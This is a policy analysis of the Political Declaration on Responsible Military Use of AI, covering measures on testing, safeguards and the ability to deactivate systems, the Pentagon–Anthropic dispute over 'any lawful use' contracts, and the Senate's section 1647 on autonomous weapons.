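According to the court's order, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies run security tests and independent evaluations before the Pentagon deploys each new version of Claude. They give the model prompts that imitate real work and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answers questions but doesn't run or supervise the evaluations. Once deployed, the model doesn't learn or change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it remotely. To update it, the company has to train a replacement.

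This meets part of measure I rather well. The evaluators are independent of the supplier, test before deployment and repeat the tests for each new version. A deployed model is static, so the measure's provision on systems that keep learning doesn't apply in its usual form. However, software around the model, such as its instructions and the databases it searches, can still change.

Choosing the prompts remains difficult. For the road program, testers can collect footage that resembles the footage analysts will use, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything a headquarters might ask a language model. The 3/n rule still works for a narrow task such as extracting dates from shipping documents, where a failure is easy to recognize. It is of little use to a commander who wants advice on whether an enemy is bluffing, because experts may disagree about which answers are failures.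 Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a model that answers a prompt correctly today may answer it wrongly tomorrow, and testers have to repeat each prompt many times.

Models that can use other software are harder to test because they can carry out a series of tasks without further direction, so testers have to examine sequences of actions as well as single answers. A small misreading at the first step may do no harm in a summary, but it may send a convoy to the wrong depot if the model can issue the order.

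### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department-wide AI platform. The Pentagon asked the company to remove all its restrictions on use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth extended the demand to every supplier of AI services, using the wording "any lawful use".

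The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier can't overrule them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that no vendor would have a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If that account is accurate, the arrangement would be unworkable when a missile is minutes away. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) likewise argues that supplier control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

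Anthropic's case is partly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude's training and testing did not support its use in lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but also because the company believed existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and because of its own values. Anthropic said it had never objected to a particular military operation, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

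Only part of this disagreement concerns the Declaration. A state needs to know if a supplier thinks its product isn't ready for a task, so that it can define uses under measure H and plan tests under measure I. Neither measure covers a supplier's judgment that the law gives citizens too little protection, which is a political position, whatever its merits. The Pentagon can fairly point out that both measures are addressed to states, so defining the uses of military AI is a government's job.

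On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to concede, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk", a legal label for the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. He told defense contractors to stop doing business with it. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable or alter its model during an operation, and that the model could "drift" or contain hidden biases.

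Anthropic sued in two courts under different statutes, and the courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it due process and violated the procurement statute it had used for one designation. The judge accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. The court also found that Anthropic had no way to access a model after deployment, and that the government had not explained in the record why the Pentagon's own tests before deployment would fail to detect drift or hidden bias.

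A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the other case, over a designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* summarizes the opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas held that balancing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

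The Pentagon has not waited for the outcome. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were speeding up the move and had begun to deploy advanced models tuned for military work. Tuning a model this way brings it closer to measure H, though "military work" is still a very broad use. Changing suppliers does not remove the difficulty, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also build general-purpose models, as Anthropic does. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records of close cooperation between the military and all four companies.

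### A broad license with narrow uses

A contract that allows any lawful use is compatible with measure H, because the license covers only what the supplier permits. The defined use is what the military has decided to do with the product and has tested it for. An army may buy a truck with no contractual limit on where it can go and still forbid crews to drive it through water deeper than it was tested in.

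For measures H and I to work with a language model, each deployment needs its own definition of the model's use. One headquarters might install a model to summarize maintenance reports, test it on 1,000 old reports and give it no access to targeting data. Another might use the same model to translate captured documents, with different tests and a linguist to check the results. The two installations would count as separate military AI capabilities under these measures, even though they use the same model under the same contract. If the first headquarters later wanted help choosing targets, it would have to write a new definition and run new tests.

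"Any lawful use" can't serve as the definition of a system's uses. Whether a use is lawful depends on things like the target, the expected civilian harm and the treaties a state has joined, and a tester can't learn from these how often the software makes mistakes. A use can also be lawful but untested. The Directive would still require the Pentagon to test an autonomous weapon built on a language model, but the Pentagon can rewrite the Directive on its own.

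The license matters in practice because even a crude contractual limit makes someone stop and ask before moving a model from one job to another. Anthropic's limits depended entirely on this, because the company couldn't enforce them through the software, see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the department used the model. Without such limits, the state itself has to make sure that someone stops and asks.

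Keeping a model to well-defined uses is hardest on a general chat platform, where thousands of people can find a new use with each prompt. The Pentagon could block certain kinds of request, give different units different versions or keep the platform away from weapons and targeting data. Measure H doesn't mention any of these controls, but without something like them, the uses would be well defined in the paperwork but not in practice. GAO found uncertainty about monitoring at some Pentagon AI projects, which gives some reason to doubt that practice will match the paperwork.

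### Fewer testers and faster fielding

While the Pentagon was buying more AI, it shrank the office that evaluates its most important weapons. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it worried that the armed services were too lenient with their own programs. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and functions that the law didn't require. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

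Testing continued because the armed services have their own operational test organizations. Those organizations are separate from the teams that develop weapons, but they answer to the leaders of the service that wants to field them. The cut therefore reduced the only part of the testing system that is independent of the service as a whole. The cut also affects fielded weapons, because section 3 of the Directive provides for data collection after the initial operational test "as directed by" this office. If the office has too few people to give those directions, the rule may remain in force but have little effect.

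There is still a serious argument for moving faster: a unit under drone attack may be safer with a defensive system that works 80% of the time than with a better one that arrives in three years. Long tests can also measure the wrong thing, because the enemy may change its tactics before they end. Software is easier to correct than an aircraft, and a month of combat can reveal faults that no test range would. The January memorandum on AI reflects similar reasoning.

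The argument for fielding software early and learning from experience is strongest where failures are easy to see and do little harm. If a program misplaces a pallet of spare parts, someone will notice, and engineers can fix the program within days. The argument is much weaker for targeting. Forces at war may generate more trials in a day than testers could in a year, but a trial counts as evidence only if someone finds out whether the software was right. After an air strike on a house, the attackers may never learn who was inside. Learning from early fielding therefore requires careful records of errors, including strikes that killed civilians, and the Pentagon has stopped funding its database of such strikes.

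## Safeguards and the ability to switch systems off

Testing won't find every fault, so armed forces also need ways to limit the damage when a system fails in use. Measure J of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* therefore calls on states to put "appropriate safeguards" in place against failures in military AI. The measure comes from the Pentagon's "governable" principle, which is shorter and stricter.

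### From a required ability to an example

The Department of Defense's governable principle requires two abilities: detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and disengaging or deactivating any deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Measure J uses "such as" to present both abilities only as examples, and it adds a further "for example" before switching a system off.

The February 2023 version, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced, was still close to the principle:

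| Subject | Governable principle | February 2023 version | Measure J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and avoiding unintended consequences | All AI | All military AI | An example of a safeguard |
| Disengaging or deactivating systems | All AI | All military AI | An example of a way to respond |
| How states provide these abilities | Design and engineering | Design and engineering | Not specified |
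| Other safeguards | No mention | Against "serious failures" | Against "failures" |
| Where safeguards may come from | No mention | Other military systems and civilian AI | No mention |

The final text drops the word "serious", so it also covers minor failures, but it no longer sets a minimum for every system. Suppose a state lays mines that have AI sensors to tell trucks from tanks but no means of remote shutdown. That would have conflicted with the February 2023 version. Under measure J, the state could fence off the minefield, put up warning signs and present these as its appropriate safeguards.

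A safeguard also no longer has to be part of the machine. For example, an accountant who checks a sample of payments before a payroll program sends them would count as one. Steene and Jenks add that safeguards can apply during design and development as well as during operations.

This flexibility makes sense because switching off a program that keeps a damaged aircraft stable could kill the crew. Falling back on simpler software might be the right response instead. A strict rule would also be awkward for missiles, since operators cannot recall many of them after launch. The principle avoids this problem only if "deployed systems" means weapon models in service rather than missiles in flight, because a military can always withdraw a faulty model.

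The change from the February 2023 version of the Declaration to the final text is easy to miss. Steene and Jenks quote a description of the Declaration under which high-consequence applications are "capable of being deactivated if they demonstrate unintended behavior". That is a fair summary of the earlier version, but states don't commit to it in the final text.

### Four kinds of trouble

Measure J refers to failures, unintended consequences and unintended behavior, and the Directive adds unintended engagements. The Directive defines failure and unintended engagement. Neither document defines the other two terms, so they have to carry their ordinary meanings. One case of each shows how they differ:

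- Failure: ice covers an armed drone's camera. The drone can't find its target and flies home, as its designers intended.
- Unintended behavior: a drone with orders to search a valley keeps circling a warm factory roof because of a quirk in its training. Nobody is hurt.
- Unintended consequence: a program that plans supply routes picks the fastest road every morning, exactly as its designers wanted. The convoys block the only road to a hospital.
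- Unintended engagement: a munition launched at an enemy radar homes in on a civilian television transmitter.

The categories overlap. The Directive defines failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended function, or an inability to perform as intended, so the drone above the factory has failed too. An engagement can be unintended even if the machine has no defect. If an operator clicks on the wrong building and the missile hits it, the weapon has worked but the attack is unintended.

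The route planner is the hardest case for measure J because it has neither broken down nor done anything its designers didn't expect. Steene and Jenks's broader reading, which would include the blocked hospital road, fits the text better than a strict reading that covers only "failures". The measure's first example of a safeguard is detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and Steene and Jenks point out that these may result from lawful conduct.

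It also affects what a state has to monitor. The route planner's status display would show no fault, so someone has to watch the road or listen to hospital staff. The measure's second example, the ability to respond, applies when systems "demonstrate unintended behavior", which the planner never does. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum covers this case better, because its standard of controllability includes monitoring a system's outcomes as well as its operation. The obvious correction is to keep the planner running and set it to avoid the hospital road.

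### Four ways to stop a system

"Disengage" and "deactivate" also lack definitions. In ordinary usage, disengaging could mean breaking off an attack or taking software out of control of a larger machine, while deactivating means switching something off. In practice, militaries can stop a system in several ways:

| Method | Trigger | If the radio link fails | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | A person notices a problem | Doesn't work from a distance | The person may notice too late or trust the machine too much |
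| Automatic termination | The system reaches a time or area limit | Still works | Misses errors inside the limits |
| Return to a safe state | A fault, a lost signal or a command | Works if engineers programmed it in advance | No state is safe everywhere |
| Self-destruction | A fault, a limit or a command | Works if engineers programmed it in advance | Irreversible, and debris can injure people |

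A safe state is a condition in which a system is unlikely to do harm. This can mean that a gun stops firing, a drone lands or a planning program returns the work to staff. Whether a state is safe depends on the surroundings. For example, an automatic drone landing that would be harmless in a field is dangerous on a highway.

Two of the Directive's rules concern stopping a weapon. The first requires the weapon to break off an attack, or consult the operator, when it can't finish within its intended limits. The second calls for controls with "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate "system functions". The word "functions" suggests partial shutdown. For example, a crew could turn off automatic firing and keep the radar running.

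Neither rule guarantees that a person can stop every weapon after launch. Only operator-supervised weapons allow this by definition. A homing missile with no radio receiver could comply if it ends its own attack at the set limits and its crew has clear procedures for arming and disarming it on the ground. In the letter that questioned the rewrite of the Directive, Gallego (2026) says the current procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination", which is accurate if termination by the weapon itself counts. A Senate committee's draft defense bill is more explicit and would require methods of intervention and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association.

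The senior review before fielding checks that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly, because stopping the weapon doesn't repair it. Measure J doesn't mention repair, though a state could treat repair as one way to respond.

### A drone with a jammed radio link

Suppose an operator sends a drone to attack an artillery piece, and the enemy jams the radio link halfway there, so the operator can no longer call the drone off. The Directive has no general rule that a weapon must turn back when it loses contact. The drone may continue as long as it can complete the attack within its limits. If it can't, it has to end the attack, because the jamming prevents it from getting further input from the operator.

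Designers must decide what the drone does when it loses its signal. If it always turns back, anyone with a jammer can stop it, but if it always continues, nobody can stop it when an ambulance pulls up beside the gun. Trump's memorandum favors continuing, since it requires the government to make sure that no adversary can "disable or degrade" AI that American forces depend on. The same sentence applies to companies, so it also rules out a shutdown switch that a supplier could use without the government's approval.

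Some drones in the war in Ukraine can already keep flying after losing contact with their operators. Tan describes Operation Spiderweb, a June 2025 attack on Russian airfields in which Ukrainian operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal, identify and prioritize targets with onboard computer vision, and detonate on impact. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous loitering munition, can reportedly select its own targets where jamming blocks radio control. Losing the link removes more human judgment with the V2U, because a person may never have chosen the target.

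Time and area limits are the natural backup, but an area limit works only if the drone can determine its position accurately. An enemy could send false satellite-navigation signals so that a drone outside its permitted area still registers as inside it. A timer is harder to spoof, and it limits how far the drone can fly even when its navigation is wrong. At 100 kilometers an hour in still air, a drone can travel about 17 kilometers in ten minutes, or five in three minutes. A commander working near a town can therefore shorten the timer to limit the damage from bad navigation, though this gives the drone less time to find its target.

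### Missile defenses and the last seconds of flight

Missile defense leaves an operator little time to give a command. If a ship's radar detects missiles 15 kilometers away, flying at 300 meters a second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. If there are 20 missiles, the crew has an average of 2.5 seconds for each, which isn't enough to check a track and decide whether to veto the shot.

The Directive's exemption for supervised defenses still depends on an operator being able to intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. That condition is easiest to meet when the damage builds up gradually, as when a ship's gun wastes ammunition on birds. If the gun mistakes an airliner for a missile, the first shot may do all the damage. Switching the gun off during a real attack could also allow the attackers to sink the ship.

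For such a weapon, safeguards set before the attack work better than an off switch. The crew can block firing toward a civilian air route, or set the gun to ignore anything slower than a certain speed. Both are appropriate safeguards under measure J, although neither can deactivate a misbehaving system. In this case, the measure's looser wording helps by directing attention to such safeguards.

A munition in its final dive poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tan reports that human operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, and had to give up control only at the final dive. Its guidance could pursue the chosen target even without a data link. A hypothetical munition diving from 200 meters at 50 meters a second would hit the ground in four seconds. In that time, an operator who sees a child run into view has to recognize the danger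 and press a button, and the munition has to steer away. In the last second or so, it may have no safe place to go, and blowing it up in the air would scatter fragments over the street.

The Directive's rule on ending an attack has no effect once the attack is physically impossible to stop, so the final decision to engage or abort has to come before the dive. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of Anduril, an American weapons company, which Tan cites, the operator of the company's Altius drone makes that decision after the drone has identified a potential target. Measure J doesn't require such a decision point or set a latest moment for stopping an attack.

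### Stopping a swarm

A stop command has to reach every drone in a swarm. If each of 50 drones independently has a 98% chance of receiving it, the chance that all 50 do is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so most of the time at least one drone would carry on. Sending the command twice raises the figure to about 98%, but only if the two attempts are independent, and a drone that misses the first because it is behind a hill will probably miss the second too.

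If engineers have programmed the drones in a swarm to cover for lost neighbors, switching off ten faulty ones may send the other 40 into areas that the operator wanted clear of drones. The operator therefore needs a command that closes an area as well as one that shuts down individual drones.

Tan gives a hard case in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The swarm is still within its time and area limits, so an automatic cutoff based only on those limits wouldn't stop it from hunting for individual tanks. Tan considers it uncertain whether the swarm should have authority to do this.

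The Directive's rule partly addresses this problem because it also covers "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". If a commander made it a constraint that the tanks remain together, the swarm would have to break off or request instructions when they dispersed. But the commander would have to think of this constraint before launch, and the engineers would have to give the swarm a way to detect dispersal, such as a maximum distance between tanks. Under measure J, a state could choose such a safeguard or rely on the time limit alone.

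### Advice that someone has already followed

Switching off advisory software prevents new mistaken recommendations but does not withdraw the ones it has already made. Suppose a headquarters discovers at noon that the previous day's update made its targeting program label grain stores as ammunition depots. The program has recommended 400 targets since the update. Forces have attacked 60 of them, and the other 340 are in strike plans, briefing slides and other units' databases. If the headquarters only switches off the program, pilots may still bomb a grain store that evening because it was on the morning's list.

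An adequate response would include suspending the 340 pending targets, warning every unit that received them and investigating the 60 attacks. That is possible only if the headquarters has recorded which version of the program produced each recommendation and where it went. A waiting period before non-urgent strikes would also give people time to discover the fault.

Measure J covers the program whether or not it counts as part of a weapon system. But its example, disengaging or deactivating "deployed systems," fits machines better than it fits advice. A state that copied the example into its own rules might never plan for a recall.

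The problem will grow if software starts to act on its own conclusions. Tan cites the company Scale AI's idea of "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. A program that reroutes fuel, reassigns aircraft and then updates the attack plan could spread an early error through all three before anyone reads the first result. Its safeguards would need a way to undo completed steps, or a pause for approval before any irreversible step.

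### A safeguard that acts by itself

The only concrete safeguard that Steene and Jenks describe is the use of AI-enabled systems that monitor space-launch vehicles and destroy them if necessary, without a human operator. They say these systems provide a greater safety margin because they react much faster than people. If a rocket traveling at two kilometers a second veers off course, it covers six kilometers while an officer takes three seconds to notice and send the destruct command.

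A military could make one machine safer by giving another machine the authority to destroy it. The second machine would itself be autonomous in the Declaration's sense, so a safeguard does not always require a person to operate a switch, contrary to the common assumption.

Space launches are unusually well suited to automatic self-destruction, though. Planners know the rocket's intended path in advance, so a computer can recognize a dangerous departure from a few measurements. Destroying a healthy rocket with nobody on board is expensive, but letting a stray one reach a city could kill many people, so engineers can reasonably set the system to act early. On a battlefield, a munition can be in the right place and still be attacking the wrong truck, and a defensive system that shuts itself down too readily may leave soldiers exposed. Automatic self-destruction is therefore a good model for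 enforcing time and area limits but a poor one for correcting mistaken identity.

An automatic safeguard can also fail. If it shares a navigation receiver with the weapon it monitors, one false signal can give both the wrong position. Measure J doesn't call for safeguards to be independent of the systems they protect. However, a safeguard that uses AI is itself a military AI capability, so it should have a defined use and be tested under measures H and I.

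### Who decides what is proportionate

Steene and Jenks say that safeguards, like testing, should be more stringent the worse the potential consequences of a failure. This is sensible, since travel-booking software doesn't need the safeguards a weapon does. The Directive likewise requires a weapon's safety features, protection against tampering and controls to be appropriate to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or of interference by outsiders.

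The commentary refers only to consequences, but likelihood matters too. A fault that could kill ten people once in a century may deserve less money than one that could kill two people every month. The Directive requires system safety in line with Military Standard 882E, a Pentagon engineering standard that classifies hazards by both severity and probability. Measure J doesn't refer to this or any other method, so two states could assess the same drone and choose different safeguards. One might require a remote abort, a timer and a self-destruct charge, while the other might require only a written order to keep the drone away from towns.

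The Declaration also doesn't name anyone to make the judgment. For American weapons, that judgment falls to the senior reviewers or, if a weapon is exempt, largely to the armed services, which also want to put the weapons into use. Measure C would involve senior officials for high-consequence systems, but only before forces start using them.

That timing is a problem because the consequences depend on where and how forces use a system. Assessing them takes both the engineers' knowledge of how a drone tends to fail and the commander's knowledge of whether there is a school under its flight path. A ten-minute timer that is proportionate over empty desert might be reckless beside a city, so a ministry can't make one judgment that suits every mission. A state could have its engineers set the outer limits, let commanders tighten them for each mission and require a senior officer's approval to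 loosen them. Measure J permits this arrangement but doesn't require it.

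## How much the wording commits a state to

The measures open with a statement of belief: "The endorsing States believe that the following measures should be implemented". If the text ended with the measures, a government could endorse it and change nothing, because believing in rigorous testing doesn't oblige anyone to test. But the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* continues with six pledges about what endorsing states "will" do:

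- implement the measures when they develop, deploy or use military AI
- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures
- support other appropriate efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful
- continue discussions with one another
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add others they find appropriate
- promote the measures to other states, without prejudice to talks in other forums

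Only the pledge to implement the measures directly concerns how a state runs its armed forces. Diplomats and press officers could keep most of the other pledges without soldiers or engineers changing how they work.

### Measure A and "these principles"

Under measure A, states should ensure that their military organizations "adopt and implement these principles". A foreign minister can endorse the Declaration without the army's purchasing office learning of it. The state falls short of measure A until the army has its own rules, such as an order that no program enters service without a written description of its use.

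The phrase "these principles" in measure A is inexact, because the Declaration calls its ten paragraphs "measures", but it most naturally refers to the other nine. The February 2023 version, which Inside Unmanned Systems reproduced, called on states to "adopt, publish, and implement principles" without specifying which ones, so a state could have written an undemanding set of its own. The final text settles the content but drops "publish". This removed the easiest check on measure A, which was whether a state had made its principles public. A ministry can now adopt them in an internal order that outsiders never read.

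Principles are harder to implement than to adopt. The Pentagon adopted its own AI principles in 2020, but six years later GAO still found project teams whose requirements reflected none of the department's tenets on responsible AI.

### Whether "will" turns advice into a promise

The argument that endorsement is a real commitment depends on reading "should" and "will implement" together. "Should" describes what a measure consists of, and "will implement" is the state's promise to do it. On this reading, a government that fields untested targeting software can't reply that it only agreed testing was a good idea.

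American officials have encouraged this reading. Steene and Jenks put the pledges under the heading "Commitments of Endorsing States", which is not in the Declaration, and quote a US fact sheet in which states "commit to strong and transparent norms". The February 2023 version of the Declaration introduced its statements as "best practices", a weaker label than the later "measures".

Under seven of the measures (A, C, E, F, G, H and I), states should also "ensure" a result, such as trained personnel or defined uses for a system. A state that promises to implement one of these promises the result, not just an effort. Measures B and D call only for "steps", and measure J for safeguards.

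The opposing argument is that a promise rules out no more than its content does. A driver who promises to drive at an appropriate speed, rather than to stay under 50 kilometers an hour, has mostly promised to follow her own judgment. Similarly, a state that promises to implement measure E has promised that its personnel will take appropriate care, and if it thinks they already do, it can keep its promise without doing anything new.

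This objection is strong for some measures and weak for others. Measure F doesn't contain the word "appropriate", so a state whose own personnel can't examine a system's data sources can't excuse the arrangement by calling it appropriate. A program falls short of measure H if nobody has plainly stated its use. The measures that depend on "appropriate" exclude little beyond doing nothing, such as giving operators no training or leaving a missile program without senior oversight. Even that minimum could matter for a state that was doing nothing before.

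### "Appropriate" in six of the ten measures

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in measures B (steps), C (oversight), E (care), G (judgments), I (testing) and J (safeguards). In the February 2023 version, only the statements on care, testing and safeguards used it, so the drafters doubled the number from three to six. Three of the six pledges also use the word.

Only some of the additions weakened the text. In measure G, "appropriate" arguably raises the standard, since it requires an officer's judgment to be suitable as well as informed by the context. Measure C gained "effectively" along with "appropriately", but lost "all" before "military AI capabilities with high-consequence applications". The clearest weakening is in measure B, where "appropriate steps" replaced "effective steps".

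"Appropriate" is only one source of looseness. The measures are loose in four ways, each with its own remedy:

| Kind of looseness | Examples | What would tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined terms | "High-consequence applications" (C), "unintended bias" (D), "critical safety features" (I) | A definition, or a list of systems that always count |
| Illustrative lists | "Such as legal reviews" (B), "such as monitoring" (I), "for example by disengaging" (J) | Making the examples a required minimum |
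| Missing thresholds | "Minimize" (D), "sufficiently understand" (G), "well-defined" (H), "rigorous" (I) | A number, or a duty on each state to set one and record it |
| No one named to judge | All ten measures | A named official, or review by other states |

Measure C covers high-consequence applications "including, but not limited to" weapons, so states can add to the category but can't leave weapons out of it. Measure B could have made legal reviews of weapons a required minimum in the same way, but it does not.

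The lack of a judge matters most, because a judge can make up for the other kinds of looseness. Many legal systems require surgeons to take reasonable care without defining it for each operation, and courts gradually make the standard more precise by applying it to individual cases. Measure E has a similar standard but no court, inspector or committee to apply it. The senior officials in measure C and the auditors in measure F examine AI systems, not whether the state has kept its promise.

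Nobody has the job of ruling on whether an endorsing state's testing is appropriate and rigorous. Suppose two endorsing states buy the same targeting program. One tests it for six months against decoys, bad weather and jamming, while the other watches the supplier demonstrate it for an afternoon. Both announce that they have carried out appropriate and rigorous testing. An afternoon's demonstration is not rigorous in any ordinary sense, but critics may never learn how long the test lasted.

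### "Appropriate information"

The pledge about publicity determines whether critics learn about the test. Its first half, that a state make its commitment public, is easy to check. The second half, on releasing "appropriate information regarding their implementation", sets no deadline, format or minimum content, and doesn't require a state to cover every measure. A press release about a training course might be enough, but permanent silence would not, because a state that "will" release appropriate information has accepted that some information is appropriate to release.

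The United States has published a lot about its rules, including the Directive and its law of war policy. Britain, another endorsing state, has published its position on when a changed system needs a new legal review. These documents don't show whether officials follow them, and the Pentagon won't say which weapons have gone through the senior review.

GAO's October 2026 report on ten Pentagon projects comes closer to evidence of what the Pentagon does in practice. But GAO wrote it for Congress rather than to fulfil the pledge, and compared the projects with the Pentagon's own tenets instead of the ten measures.

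### A more exact text from the Senate

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would bind the Pentagon by statute to rules on several of the same subjects (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). Section 1647 largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted, according to the Arms Control Association. The section would also make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses of autonomy".

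| Subject | Declaration | Section 1647 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | No measure | Operators can supervise a weapon during its mission |
| Termination | One example of a response (J) | Commanders or operators can stop the use of force at every stage |
| Fail-safes | "Appropriate safeguards" (J) | Manual control if an enemy jams, deceives or attacks the system |
| Target-selection records | No measure | Records of target data, decision logic and operators' actions |
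| Incidents | No measure | A central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses |
| Repeat approval | No measure | Each approval lasts three years |
| Nuclear weapons | No measure | No use of AI for the decision to launch or detonate |

Records of a system's use would make a vague standard easier to check, but Measure F provides only for development records. If a drone hit a bus, records of its use would show investigators what the software had detected, why it selected the bus and what the operator did next. Investigators could then use this evidence to argue about whether the operator exercised appropriate judgment.

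The incident repository would also include cases in which a system selected a target against its commander's intent but nobody fired. It is modeled on aviation safety reporting, which collects near misses because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Operators could report concerns about reliability or confusing controls without fear of reprisal. The public might see little of this because the usual secrecy rules would apply, but the Pentagon would have to report to Congress every year until 2037 on how it was carrying out the section.

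The bill also has loopholes. The rules on supervision, termination, fail-safes and records apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first three also apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the Pentagon could argue that a missile without a radio receiver needs no means of termination after launch. Under another clause, nothing in the section prevents the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based capabilities in a crisis or war, when the pressure to skip steps is greatest.

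The bill also does not settle what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, a phrase that the Arms Control Association says has lacked a clear definition. The bill divides autonomous weapons into two "levels of human judgment", but it defines those levels by risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The level affects how much testing a weapon needs, but the bill does not specify how much human judgment either level requires.

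Section 1647 names officials to apply its standards. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the secretary designates, would approve each system after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The bill would require only that one approval, while the Directive requires three officials to approve a weapon, although the Arms Control Association describes the provision as codifying the existing review. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to ensure that every covered system is properly tested, however small the program. That would close a gap in the Directive, but the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

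The section applies only to lethal autonomous weapons and to AI that supports lethal targeting. The second category seems to cover software such as Maven, which doesn't need senior review under the Directive. But the bill exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which could exclude that software here too.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. The committee approved it by 18 to 9 on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). Senate Democrats then blocked it in protest at the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The vote on 14 July was 50 to 46 in favor of proceeding, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). Eight days later, the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense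 Spending Bill*, 2026).

In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to include "robust guardrails". Negotiators can therefore still weaken section 1647 or drop it.

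Under the section, with its present exceptions, the Pentagon could not abolish the requirement of human judgment for the weapons covered, but it would keep wide discretion over how to meet it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer are therefore too confident when they write that a provision by Senator Mark Kelly, parts of which are in the section, would keep humans involved in lethal force and so effectively override President Trump's order to rewrite the Directive.

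### The missing statement on nuclear weapons

The February 2023 version of the Declaration called on states to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons. Inside Unmanned Systems and the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quoted the sentence, and the Examiner called it "a cardinal proposal". The final text has no equivalent and does not contain the word "nuclear".

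The sentence on nuclear weapons was one of the firmest in the February 2023 version. It didn't define "critical", but it covered "all" critical actions, used the stronger term "human control", and wasn't softened by "appropriate" or "such as". Removing it therefore took out a clear limit as well as the topic of nuclear weapons.

The February 2023 sentence was also broader than the Senate committee's ban. Suppose an AI program scans satellite data for missile launches and mistakes a research rocket for an attack. The February 2023 sentence would have called for people to control and take part in producing the warning, because the warning informs the decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1647 would let the program issue the warning by itself, as long as a person made the decision to launch. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee also left out a ban on using AI to target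 nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

Removing the sentence did not cancel commitments that states had made elsewhere. France, Britain and the United States had used the same wording in a 2022 working paper, as SIPRI (2025) points out. The Blueprint for Action, a broader text on military AI from the 2024 summit in the same series as the one in The Hague, also refers to nuclear weapons.

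### Whether the loose wording was worth it

Loose wording made the Declaration easier to endorse. Stricter demands would probably have put some states off. If Depp is right, many governments objected to the nuclear sentence, for example.

The wording is also general because the measures cover so many kinds of system. The US fact sheet presents the norms as applying "regardless of a system's functionality or scope of potential effects", and no single error rate suits both a payroll program and a missile. The Senate committee could be more exact partly because its rules cover far fewer systems; a duty to keep target-selection records, for example, would make no sense for accounting software.

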